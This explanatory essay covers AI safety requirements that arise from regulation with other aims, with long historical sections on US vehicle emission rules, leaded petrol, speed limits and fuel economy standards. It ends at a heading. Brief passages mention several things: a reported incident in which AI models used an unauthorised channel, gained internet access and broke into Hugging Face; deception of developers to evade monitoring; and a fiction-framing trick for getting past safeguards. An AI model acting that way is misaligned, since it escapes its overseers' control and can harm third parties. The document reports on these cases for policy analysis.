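# AI safety requirements that arise from regulation aimed at other goals

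## What does it mean for an AI safety measure to come from a rule about something else?

Indirect regulation makes a safety measure compulsory, or at least hard to avoid, through a rule that the government adopted for another goal, such as cleaner air, lower fuel use, privacy, or keeping advanced technology from rival countries. Obeying the rule leads a company to make its product safer or, sometimes, more dangerous. This pattern is older than artificial intelligence, but it now applies to AI because governments worry about what the most capable models can do, and few have laws that deal with those models directly. In June 2026, for example, the US government imposed an export control order, which it lifted after Anthropic, a large AI company, had strengthened the safeguards on one of its models.

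### Three forms

Suppose a finance ministry taxes AI services by how much people use them. To prevent evasion, it requires every company that runs such a service to keep, for five years, tamper-proof logs of what its models do. The ministry wants only revenue. Two years later, an AI system breaks into a hospital's computers, and investigators can reconstruct the attack step by step because the tax logs exist. That gain is an incidental effect, meaning a safety gain or loss that the people who adopted the rule did not seek. If thieves steal the logs, along with a few million private conversations, that loss is also an incidental effect.

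A repurposed power is an existing legal power that officials deliberately use for a safety goal lawmakers did not have in mind when they created it. For example, a health ministry might license laboratories under an old hygiene law that lets it set conditions on the equipment they use. If its officials fear that an AI model could coach an amateur through growing a dangerous virus, but they have no statute on AI models, they can add a licence condition without changing the hygiene law. The condition could require that laboratories only use a model that refuses such requests from all users, inside and outside laboratories. The company behind the model would then have to add the refusal or lose every laboratory in the country as a customer.

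In October 2026, for example, eight US states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under their consumer protection laws. They claim that the chatbot hurt children and deceived adults, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

An attached provision is a safety clause inside a law whose main subject is something else. For example, a bill to renew farm subsidies might also require developers of large AI models to report serious accidents within three days. The clause is explicitly about AI, but many members would vote for the bill because of its farm provisions. In the US, safety clauses can be attached to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties to add limits on AI chip exports to that bill. Export limits are only loosely related to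 model safety, but the legislative technique is the same.

Whoever uses a repurposed power or adds an attached provision wants the safety gain and may check whether it arrives, but nobody plays that role for an incidental effect. The tax inspectors in the example would accept logs that are useless to an investigator, as long as the tax calculations were correct.

### Purpose and effect

A rule's stated purpose is the goal given in its text or in the record of its adoption, usually in the opening article, the preamble or the debates. SB 53, a California law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), begins with a list of findings. In the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and says the act aims to address catastrophic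 risk. The requirements SB 53 places on companies to address those dangers are therefore direct regulation.

A rule's effect is harder to establish, because it is the difference between what companies do under the rule and what they would have done anyway. According to the findings in SB 53, the major AI companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so counting the frameworks on their websites would overstate the law's effect. Indirect rules need the same comparison, but nobody may have collected the safety figures needed to make it for a tax or a hygiene law.

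No clear line separates laws about AI safety from laws about something else. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the official text of Article 1 of the European Union's AI Act. Under that article, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The same sentence therefore includes a trade goal and a safety goal, and the Act's main legal basis is a power over the market. Consumer protection law is less directly about AI safety, since legislators wanted to protect buyers but were mostly thinking of products such as loans and toasters, and the invented tax is less directly about it still.

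So "unrelated" is a matter of degree. One way to place a rule on the scale is to ask whether the people who adopted it would have counted the safety gain as part of its success. A legislator who voted for a consumer protection law might well count a safer chatbot, whereas a finance minister would be glad about the hospital but would still measure success by revenue.

Stated purposes can mislead, because legislators vote for the same text for different reasons, and a government with an unpopular aim may put a popular one in the preamble. But anyone can look up a stated purpose, which isn't possible with a motive.

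### What counts as an AI safety requirement

People who call for AI safety requirements usually mean some mix of six measures. The earliest is testing before release, in which the company, or outsiders it gives access to, try to find out what a new model could do if misused or acting on its own. The dangers they test for are large. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic" risk as one that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage.

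Safeguards against misuse are technical measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, describes three current ones in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Companies run a classifier, a program that screens the model's output and blocks some of it. They also leave harmful material out of the training data and give versions without guardrails only to partners they trust. None of these measures is fully reliable. Wisor points out that a user who wants to build a weapon can claim to be writing a novel about a character who builds one.

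Protecting model weights is a matter of computer security. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. For practical purposes they are the model, so a thief who copies them can run it on other machines, where the developer can't apply its classifiers or enforce its usage rules, however good they are.

Incident reporting means telling an authority when something has gone wrong. Incidents can include more than injuries. Under SB 53, they include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

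Human oversight means that a person can follow what a system is doing and step in. This gets harder as companies run groups of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. CBS News reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models communicating through an unauthorised channel gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software. The remaining measure is the ability to shut a system down. This is harder than it sounds, because it depends on who controls the switch and whether it still works once copies are running on many companies' machines.

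### Developers and deployers

The developer is the company that trains a model. The deployer is the company that builds it into a product or service, or uses it in its work, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website or a hospital that uses a model to sort referrals. Only the developer can retrain the model or guard the original weights. A deployer can restrict what the model is used for, put a person in charge of it and turn the product off.

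Legal texts distinguish developers from deployers differently, which causes some confusion. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the AI Act's definitions, defines a company that develops a model and puts it on the market as a "provider", and one that integrates a model into its own system as a "downstream provider". The term "deployer" covers only an organisation that uses a system under its authority. In California, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to third parties, so the developer is the one that deploys it. One company can also hold both roles. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that classification under the AI Act depends on the facts, regardless of the contract, and that the roles are harder to distinguish when businesses want AI trained on their own data.

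The distinction between developers and deployers affects whom indirect regulation binds. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, place both in a chain of seven kinds of actor, from chip designers to end users, and argue that rules become blunter the further up the chain they apply. Rules that legislators wrote for business in general tend to bind deployers, such as banks and hospitals. A developer may encounter these rules only through a customer's demands, as with the laboratories above, and can ignore those demands if the customer is small.

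### The law on AI itself in December 2026

Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025 and almost 150 enactments, on subjects from faked videos to biased decision systems. Very few state AI laws require frontier developers to take the measures above. California's SB 53 has done so since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois sets the same limit, shortened to 24 hours where life is in imminent danger, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*, and also requires independent audits.

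The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) confirmed on 2 December. In September 2026 the White House concluded a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia that asks for internal monitoring teams, outside audits and a board committee to oversee them. The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and incident reports and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any statute as uncertain while President Trump holds the White House. His administration has spent a year trying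 to override state AI laws but so far has no statute that would let it do so, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts.

The European Union has gone further, with duties for providers of general-purpose models that have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can also evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The first duty listed is model evaluation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), and the rest are in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. A code of practice explains the duties in detail. Signing it is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance in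 another way.

The table sets the six measures against the two regimes that already bind frontier developers.

| Measure | California, SB 53 | European Union, AI Act Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Large developers publish summaries of their own risk assessments by the time of release | Providers evaluate their models |
| Safeguards against misuse | Large developers publish their approach to mitigations and must follow it | Providers assess and mitigate systemic risks |
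| Protection of weights | The published framework covers security for unreleased weights | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Without undue delay |
| Human oversight | The framework covers models that get round oversight during internal use | Not named |
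| Ability to shut down | Not named | Not named |

"Large" in California means annual revenue above $500 million, and a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework and breaks the law if it departs from it, but the law sets no minimum standard to meet. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's study of the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. An open letter from civil society groups and researchers, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), calls a similar reliance on companies' own declarations a weakness of the European system and asks for the capacity to verify them. The Commission did, however, send model providers its first formal requests for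 information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and by late November it was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their safety incidents.

In one narrow field, European law now requires safeguards directly. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has adequate technical protections. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) lists refusal training and output filtering among the recitals' examples of such protections.

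Washington has nothing comparable for frontier models in general. Federal officials who wanted to force a safeguard on one in 2026 had to look to laws on other subjects, and officials did so. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes an administration that opposes AI regulation but steers the industry through export controls, procurement guidelines and voluntary testing frameworks. It reports that companies complain mainly about uncertainty, because with few published standards they can end up having to follow personalities and politics as closely as policy.

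## How did car emission standards reduce lead and carbon monoxide poisoning?

American rules on car exhaust are a much older example of regulation that improved safety beyond its target, and researchers have had decades to measure the results. In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make carmakers cut emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) from new cars. The exhaust limits did not cover lead, but carmakers met them with a device that leaded petrol ruins. Oil companies therefore had to sell unleaded petrol, and the amount of lead in Americans' blood fell steeply. Fewer people also died from breathing exhaust in enclosed spaces.

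### From exhaust limits to unleaded petrol

Under the amendments, cars of model year 1975 had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone each deadline by one year at most. Congress left the method to the carmakers, who had no technology that could meet the limits. Ann Johnson, a historian of technology, describes in Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016) how they came to use the catalytic converter, an exhaust unit containing a substance that speeds up chemical reactions (a catalyst). The converter turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Later versions also split nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and oxygen. The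 EPA now rates new cars as roughly 99% cleaner than 1970 models for these pollutants.

Refiners had put lead compounds in petrol since the 1920s as a cheap way to prevent "knock", which happens when fuel burns too early in the engine. Lead sticks to the catalyst inside a converter and stops it working. Congress had anticipated this problem and given the EPA power to ban any additive that would significantly impair an emission control device, as Judge Wright (1974) explained in *Amoco Oil Company et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

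The EPA used that power in January 1973. From 1 July 1974, any station that sold 200,000 gallons or more a year had to offer at least one unleaded grade, with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, compared with up to 4 grams in leaded petrol. A station that put leaded petrol in a car with a catalytic converter risked a fine of $10,000 a day, and new cars had fuel inlets that only an unleaded nozzle would fit. Oil companies sued, mainly because of the cost. Years of leaded fuel had left deposits in their tanks, pipes and lorries, some of which they would have to clean or replace, though refining petrol without lead was neither difficult nor very expensive. The court upheld nearly all of the rule in May 1974.

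Demand for unleaded petrol grew partly through choices that the exhaust limits left to carmakers. In April 1973 the EPA postponed the 1975 limits by a year and set weaker interim limits. It expected every new car in California, about a tenth of the national market, to need a converter, but thought that most models sold elsewhere could do without one. Ford then told a Senate subcommittee that it would need converters on about 15% of its cars outside California. General Motors expected to fit them in most cases, perhaps all, partly because they made compliance more certain without hurting fuel economy. If carmakers had found an engine that could meet the limits while running on leaded petrol, the exhaust rules would have done little to reduce lead pollution.

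### The separate health rule

The EPA also regulated lead directly, using the clause in the same section of the Act that covers additives whose emissions endanger public health. This rule required refiners to reduce the lead in their petrol whether or not the cars that burned it had converters.

Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, describe the fight over the rule to remove lead from petrol. They drafted the rule as young EPA employees, so they are not neutral, but they report the opposing arguments in some detail. One opposing argument was that the rule was unnecessary, because lead would disappear anyway as drivers replaced old cars with ones that had catalytic converters. Bridbord and Hanson replied that this would take too long, and that carmakers might yet invent a clean engine that ran on leaded petrol.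 Manufacturers of lead additives made the same argument against regulation again in the early 1980s. An indirect rule can therefore make a direct one harder to adopt, since opponents can say that the problem is already going away without it.

The evidence on health was also thinner than it is now. The federal health department opposed the rule, and its secretary wrote that there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public. The EPA issued the rule in December 1973, after an environmental group obtained a court order giving the agency 30 days to decide. Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in January 1975. The full court (D.C. Circuit, 1976) restored it the following year and accepted that a significant risk of harm was enough to justify it.

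Even then, the EPA postponed the limits until October 1979, according to *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003). Large refiners then had to average no more than 0.8 grams of lead per gallon. A year later the limit fell to 0.5 grams. The average covered leaded and unleaded petrol together, so a refiner could comply by making more unleaded petrol without reducing the lead in its leaded petrol, or even while increasing it. In its early years, the health rule therefore depended, like the converter rule, on the growing number of cars with catalytic converters.

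In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the limits on lead in petrol. According to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, all sides expected the government to weaken them, but in October 1982 the EPA made them stricter. New health evidence had strengthened the case for doing so. Several large refiners had also already paid for equipment to replace lead, and stood to benefit if their smaller competitors were held to the same standard. From then on the limit applied only to leaded petrol, and it fell from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in 1985 and 0.1 in 1986.

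### How much of the fall each rule can claim

Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the limits on refineries produced about 36% of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Most of the other 64% came from drivers replacing their old cars with ones that had catalytic converters. By 1981, the two rules together had cut petrol lead by as much as new cars alone would have by around 1987.

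The estimate starts in 1979, about four years after converters began reducing lead use, so the converter rule's share of the fall since 1974 is probably larger than 64%. That makes this indirect route the bigger cause of the fall, while the health rule mainly sped it up.

The rules also reinforced each other, which blurs the division. Leaded petrol was cheaper at the pump, and some drivers ruined their catalytic converters by using it. When the EPA analysed the 0.1 gram limit in the mid-1980s, it therefore counted a co-benefit, meaning a benefit other than the rule's intended one. With less lead on sale, fewer converters would fail and cars would emit less of the other pollutants. The EPA valued this at $222 million for 1986, the gain to children's health at about $600 million, and the cost to refiners and drivers at $608 million. It also estimated a benefit of more than $5 billion a year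 from lower blood pressure among adults, but the other benefits exceeded the cost even without that figure.

### Lead in people's blood

Removing lead from petrol improves health only if people then absorb less lead. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, lists loss of IQ and shortened attention span among lead's effects on children, and heart disease, stroke and early death among its effects on adults.

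The main American evidence comes from a national health survey that ran from February 1976 to February 1980. The CDC, the federal public health agency, reported that average blood lead among people aged six months to 74 years fell by 36.7% over that period, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre. According to LEAD Action News, a campaign newsletter, the survey covered 27,801 people, of whom 9,933 were tested for lead.

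Annest and his colleagues published their full analysis in 1983, with a slightly smaller drop in blood lead of 5.4 micrograms, or about 37%. The drop remained after they adjusted for age, sex, race, income, region, season and how urban an area was, and they found no sign of laboratory error. They thought changes in diet or exposure to paint were unlikely to explain it, but blood lead closely tracked the amount of lead in petrol.

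Bridbord and Hanson credit this fall to the health rule, which in their account took effect in 1976. But by the dates in Newell and Rogers, refiners did not have to meet the health limits until four months before the survey ended. Some refiners may have cut lead early to prepare, but converter cars are the likelier cause of most of the drop. There was still plenty of lead for them to displace in 1976. According to the ruling in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, about 90% of American petrol still contained lead that year, although most cars of the two latest model years had converters.

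An experiment in the Italian city of Turin measured petrol's contribution to blood lead more directly than a correlation can. Petrol there had for a time contained lead from Broken Hill, an Australian mine whose lead has a distinctive mix of isotopes (variants of the same element with different masses). After 1979 the amount of Broken Hill lead in residents' blood fell by 30%, which suggests that petrol supplied roughly that share of the lead in their bodies. This confirms that petrol lead reaches the blood. But removing a source that supplies 30% of the lead can't by itself produce the 37% fall seen in the United States, so either petrol supplied a larger share there or other sources of lead declined too.

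Pirkle, Brody and colleagues (1994) extended the record of blood lead levels to 1991. They compared 9,832 people from the 1976–1980 survey with 12,119 from a new national survey in 1988–1991, and added a survey of 5,682 Mexican Americans from 1982–1984. Bridbord and Hanson cite this study among the evidence that removing lead from petrol contributed most to the decline, and that reducing lead in food and paint contributed less. According to a CDC figure they report, the share of children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between 1976–1980 and 1999–2002.

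*Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (Cerling, Fernandez and Smith, 2026) reports lead levels in 47 hair samples from the Salt Lake City area, including some that families had kept since the early twentieth century. The average fell from about 50 parts per million in the 1970s to 15 in the 1980s and 0.5 after 2020. The sample is small, and two large lead smelters in the area also closed, so the study supports the overall decline but is a poor guide to how much of it came from taking lead out of petrol.

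### Carbon monoxide deaths

Carbon monoxide kills by stopping the blood from carrying oxygen. The exhaust limits were meant to reduce the amount that traffic releases into outdoor city air, but a car that emits less is also less deadly in a closed garage.

Mott, Wolfe and colleagues (2002), in *National Vehicle Emissions Policies and Practices and Declining US Carbon Monoxide–Related Mortality*, examined every American death from 1968 to 1998 in which carbon monoxide from a source other than fire played a part. They separated accidents from suicides and compared the yearly rates with the EPA's estimates of carbon monoxide emissions from cars. Those emissions fell by an estimated 76% after catalytic converters were introduced in 1975.

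| Deaths from car exhaust | Accidents | Suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per million people per year, around 1975 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Rate by 1998 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Estimated decline | 81.3% | 43.3% |
| Decline associated with each cut of 10 grams of carbon monoxide per mile | 21.3% | 5.9% |

The estimated declines come from a regression on every year of data, so they differ slightly from declines calculated from only the first and last rates. Mott and colleagues calculate that about 11,700 more people might have died by 1998 if the accident rate had stayed at its level before 1975.

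A before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without cleaner cars, because every American state got them at about the same time. Better emergency care or greater awareness of the danger could also have saved lives over the 23 years, and the emission figures are estimates. The converter is still a convincing explanation for much of the fall in accidental deaths, because their rate dropped roughly in step with emissions. In Britain, which did not yet have emission controls on cars, the rate of accidental exhaust deaths rose slightly between 1968 and 1984 while the American rate was falling.

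The evidence on suicides is much weaker. The rate fell by about half as much and was only loosely connected with emissions. Many other things affect suicide, and a drop in deaths from one cause does not show how many people survived.

Shelef (1992), in *Unanticipated Benefits of Automotive Emission Control*, estimated that emission controls prevented about 1,200 accidental deaths and 1,400 suicides in 1987. The figure for accidents is more than twice the yearly average of about 500 implied by Mott and colleagues, though Shelef also allowed for the growing number of cars. Shelef compared the deaths avoided with a projected reduction of fewer than 500 cancers a year and concluded that the unanticipated benefits "far overshadow the intended benefits". This conclusion is overstated, because cancer was only one of the harms that cleaner air was supposed to reduce.

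Catalytic converters did not eliminate carbon monoxide poisoning. Alary and Salines (2004), in *National policies and practices regarding vehicle emissions*, point out that carbon monoxide from all sources still killed about 500 Americans a year by accident, and that people still die from the exhaust of newer cars. Converters lose efficiency as they age, and a car running in a badly ventilated space uses up the oxygen.

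### Did exhaust limits also lead to electronic safety systems?

A further claim is that exhaust limits put sensors and computers into cars, and that safety engineers later built on these to develop systems such as antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard.

Johnson's history supports the claim that emission standards led carmakers to add sensors and computers. To cut nitrogen oxides, engineers added a device that lowered the combustion temperature once the engine was hot, and it needed a temperature sensor. The catalytic converter worked well only if combustion was steady, which required more sensors for temperature and oxygen. As the limit on nitrogen oxides fell from 3.1 grams per mile in 1975 to 0.07 in 2004, engineers eventually stopped adding devices to the exhaust and had a computer manage combustion continuously. By about 1990, in Johnson's account,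 carmakers were redesigning the car as a computer on wheels. Cars became more reliable as a result, which few people had expected.

The history does not support the claim about safety systems. Johnson dates electronic fuel injection and antilock brakes to the late 1960s, before the 1970 amendments, so exhaust limits can't have started either. She also doesn't trace any safety system to electronics that carmakers had installed to control emissions. She reports that road deaths fell from 20.6 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.3 in 2013, and credits regulation. But that regulation includes the safety standards themselves, and fuel economy standards also changed cars over the same years.

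A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Carmakers save money by using the same parts across many models, so demand for emission electronics may have made sensors and processors cheap enough for safety systems to reach ordinary cars sooner. Johnson does not give the records of prices or shared parts needed to show this. Computer control also let carmakers cheat in a new way. Volkswagen wrote software that kept nitrogen oxides down during official tests and let them rise on the road.

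### The end of leaded petrol and the aim of the Act

The converter rule and the health rule reached their common end 26 years after the amendments.

| Year | Exhaust limits and unleaded petrol | Health limits on lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Congress orders 90% cuts in exhaust pollution | Congress lets the EPA restrict additives that endanger health |
| 1973 | EPA requires the sale of unleaded petrol | EPA orders refiners to reduce lead |
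| 1974 | Unleaded petrol goes on sale nationwide | |
| 1975 | Converters appear on new models | Three judges strike the limits down |
| 1976 | | The full appeals court restores them |
| 1979 | | Refiners have to meet the first limits |
| 1986 | | The limit falls to 0.1 grams per gallon |
| 1996 | A ban ends leaded petrol for road vehicles | The same ban ends the phase-down |

The ban changed little, because by 1988 the amount of lead in American petrol had already fallen by 99%, according to the National Academies. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* names Algeria as the last country to ban leaded petrol, in 2021. Bridbord and Hanson argue that the American health rule mattered abroad because not every country requires catalytic converters, and governments that don't require them need another reason to remove lead.

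The fall in lead served the Clean Air Act's stated purpose, which is to protect the air "so as to promote the public health and welfare", as the National Academies' *Management of Carbon Monoxide Air Quality* quotes it. In its first notice on leaded petrol, in January 1971, the EPA cited both a possible danger to health and the needs of the catalytic converter, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011). The people who adopted these rules would certainly have counted less lead in children's blood as a success. Because they cared about it, they could also act when the indirect route proved slow, and the EPA added its own limits.

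Legislators were thinking less about deaths in garages, but those deaths involved the same gas, carbon monoxide, and the same kind of harm that the limits addressed outdoors. Johnson writes that nobody at the time foresaw the computerised car.

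## How did two fuel-saving laws affect road deaths?

After the oil crisis of 1973, the United States adopted two laws to save fuel. The first, a national speed limit of 55 mph (89 km/h), probably saved several thousand lives a year at first. Good studies disagree about whether the second, a set of fuel economy standards for new cars, cost lives or saved them. Unlike the catalytic converter, which reduced both pollution and poisoning, fuel-saving measures can make people more or less safe. Driving slower saves petrol and makes crashes less deadly, but making cars lighter to save petrol can make crashes worse for the people inside.

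### The 55 mph limit

In November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo on the United States, President Nixon proposed a limit of 50 mph for cars and 55 mph for lorries and buses. He cited data showing that each kind of vehicle was most fuel-efficient at around those speeds. California's lorry operators objected that mixing two speeds on one road was dangerous. Congress settled on 55 mph for all vehicles, and Nixon signed the law on 2 January 1974.

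Except for a wartime limit in the 1940s, the states had always set their own speed limits. Congress left them that power but made the limit a condition of federal highway money. Twenty-nine states had to lower their limits. Nevada tested the arrangement in 1986 by posting a 70 mph limit on three miles of Interstate 80. The federal highway agency withheld the state's highway money at once, and the new limit lapsed because Nevada's legislators had written the statute to cancel itself if that happened.

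The threat of losing highway money was more effective at getting states to post the 55 mph limit than at getting drivers to obey it. From 1981 a state could lose up to 10% of its highway money if more than half the free-flowing traffic on its 55 mph roads broke the limit. A New York survey in 1982 found 83% of drivers on the state's interstates speeding, and Texas found 82% on its rural interstates in 1985. Arizona, Idaho, Montana and Nevada replaced the usual speeding fine with a $5 to $15 charge for wasting energy if the driver stayed within the old limit. The 55 mph limit could still reduce speeds where most drivers broke it, because someone driving at 62 mph on a road where people used to drive at 70 is speeding but going slower than before.

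### What ten miles an hour does in a crash

The energy of a moving car is proportional to the square of its speed. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* gives this as a reason why faster traffic so greatly increases the severity of injuries. Slowing from 65 to 55 mph cuts a car's speed by about 15% but its energy by about 28%, leaving less for the brakes, the bodywork and the passengers to absorb.

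The same arithmetic applies to stopping. Suppose two identical cars start braking equally hard at the same point, one from 55 mph and the other from 65. The faster car is still moving at √(65² − 55²), or about 35 mph, when it reaches the spot where the slower one stops. If there is a stationary lorry just beyond that spot, the slower car stops short of it, but the faster one hits it at nearly 35 mph and its driver may die.

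### How many lives the limit saved

About 9,000 fewer people died on American roads in 1974 than in 1973. But petrol was scarce and expensive, so people also drove less, and part of the drop would have happened without the speed limit. In *55: A Decade of Experience* (1984), the National Academies' Transportation Research Board tried to separate the effect of the speed limit from that of reduced driving.

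Americans drove only about 2.5% fewer miles in 1974. At the previous year's death rate per mile, that explains a drop of fewer than 1,500 deaths out of the 9,000. The speed limit can't account for all of the rest, because cars and roads were also getting safer. The shortage may also have changed which trips people made, for instance by discouraging late-night leisure driving, which is riskier per mile than commuting. After allowing for such changes, the board estimated that slower and more uniform traffic saved 3,000 to 5,000 lives in 1974, and 2,000 to 4,000 in each later year up to 1983. Cars travelling at the same speed overtake and hit each other less often, which is roughly what the lorry operators had argued.

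That is a third to a little over half of the first year's fall, a wide range that suggests how hard it is to separate the law's effect from other causes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued that the drop was a statistical blip that had faded by 1978. *Temporal trends in motor vehicle fatalities in the United States* shows death rates declining for both sexes and in every age group between 1968 and 2010, so almost any road law of the period would look successful in a simple before-and-after comparison. A later National Academies study of speed limits accepted that speed is strongly linked to the severity of crashes, but concluded that the data were not good enough to measure the effect of changing limits precisely.

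The limit did much less to save fuel, its stated purpose. By one estimate, it saved between 0.2% and 1% of national fuel consumption. Americans drove only about a tenth of their miles on rural interstates, where the limit slowed traffic most.

### Higher limits and the deaths that followed

By 1987 the oil shortage was long over, and Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates. Forty states had done so by the end of 1988. In 1995 Congress repealed the national limit and let states set their own.

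These changes let researchers measure the effect of speed limits again, this time when limits rose and without a fuel shortage that could also have affected deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, estimated that the 1987 change raised deaths on the affected rural roads by 25% to 30%. It attributed about a third of the increase to extra traffic and the rest to speed.

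*Long-Term Effects of Repealing the National Maximum Speed Limit in the United States* (Friedman, Hedeker and Richter, 2009) studied the decade after the full repeal. It used a statistical model to attribute 12,545 deaths from 1995 to 2005 to higher limits, with an uncertainty range of about 8,700 to 16,400. Deaths rose by 3.2% across all roads, 4.0% on urban interstates and 9.1% on rural ones. The largest increase came on the roads where limits rose most, which is consistent with a real effect of speed.

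*Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy* questions the focus on motorways. In 2008, 77% of American road deaths happened at 55 mph or below, including 29% at 55 mph, and only 20% happened at 65 mph or above. A lower limit on interstates would also cost money to police and make journeys longer. This is a good argument about where a government should spend its effort, but it doesn't undermine the estimate, because a rise in interstate deaths can be real even though most road deaths happen elsewhere.

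In their paper on the 1987 change, *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, Lave and Elias (1994) made a more damaging objection to studies of this kind. Interstates are among the safest roads, so if a higher limit draws drivers onto them from winding two-lane roads, deaths can rise on the interstates but fall in the state as a whole. Police can also spend less time stopping people for driving at 60 on empty interstates and more time on useful work. The head of South Dakota's highway patrol complained in 1986 that he would rather have his officers out on a Friday night looking for drunk drivers. Lave and Elias found that the 65 mph limit reduced the death rate across all of a state's roads by 3.4% to 5.1%.

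Friedman and colleagues also counted deaths on all types of road and still found a net increase, but they studied a different and larger change in the law. Higher limits very probably caused more deaths on the roads where they applied. The net effect across all roads is less certain, although the physics and the more recent estimate both suggest an increase.

### Fuel economy standards and the weight of cars

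In 1975, to reduce American dependence on Middle Eastern oil, Congress ordered carmakers to improve the fuel economy of their cars. The standards apply to a company's whole fleet, not to each car. They began at 18 miles per gallon for model year 1978 and reached 27.5 for 1985. A company that missed its target paid a fine for each car sold.

The average is a harmonic mean, so it reflects the fuel the cars would burn if each drove the same distance. A company that sells one car doing 20 miles per gallon and one doing 40 has an average of 26.7, because driving each car 100 miles would take 7.5 gallons for 200 miles in total. Companies were free to raise their average by designing better engines, but also by making their cars lighter or selling more small ones, and many did both.

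Critics of the standards argue that this cost lives, because a heavy car protects the people in it. In a head-on collision, the sudden change in speed that injures people is shared out in inverse proportion to weight:

change in speed of car 1 = closing speed × weight of car 2 / (weight of car 1 + weight of car 2)

If two cars that each weigh 1,500 kg collide head-on at a closing speed of 60 mph, each car's velocity changes by 30 mph. If one weighs 1,000 kg and the other 2,000 kg, the average weight is still 1,500 kg, but the light car's velocity changes by 40 mph and the heavy car's by only 20. A common rule of thumb among crash researchers is that the risk of death rises with the fourth power of this change. By that rule, the risk more than triples in the light car and falls by 80% in the heavy one, so the average risk rises by about two-thirds.

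If both cars instead weigh 1,000 kg, each again changes speed by 30 mph, as it did when both weighed 1,500 kg. In this simple model, a lower average weight does no harm, but a wider spread of weights does a lot. In real crashes, a heavy car can also knock down a tree that would stop a light one, and a bigger car has more bodywork to crumple before the impact reaches the driver. But pedestrians and cyclists are safer when cars are lighter.

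The standards affected the spread of vehicle weights as well as the average. They set easier targets for light trucks, a class that includes pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles. In 1991 the targets for light trucks ranged from 19.1 to 20.7 miles per gallon, depending on the type, compared with 27.5 for cars. Light trucks rose from about 10% of the market in 1979 to 47% in 2001, although the easier targets were only one reason for their popularity. Drivers of lighter cars were therefore increasingly likely to encounter much heavier vehicles.

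### One law, two opposite estimates

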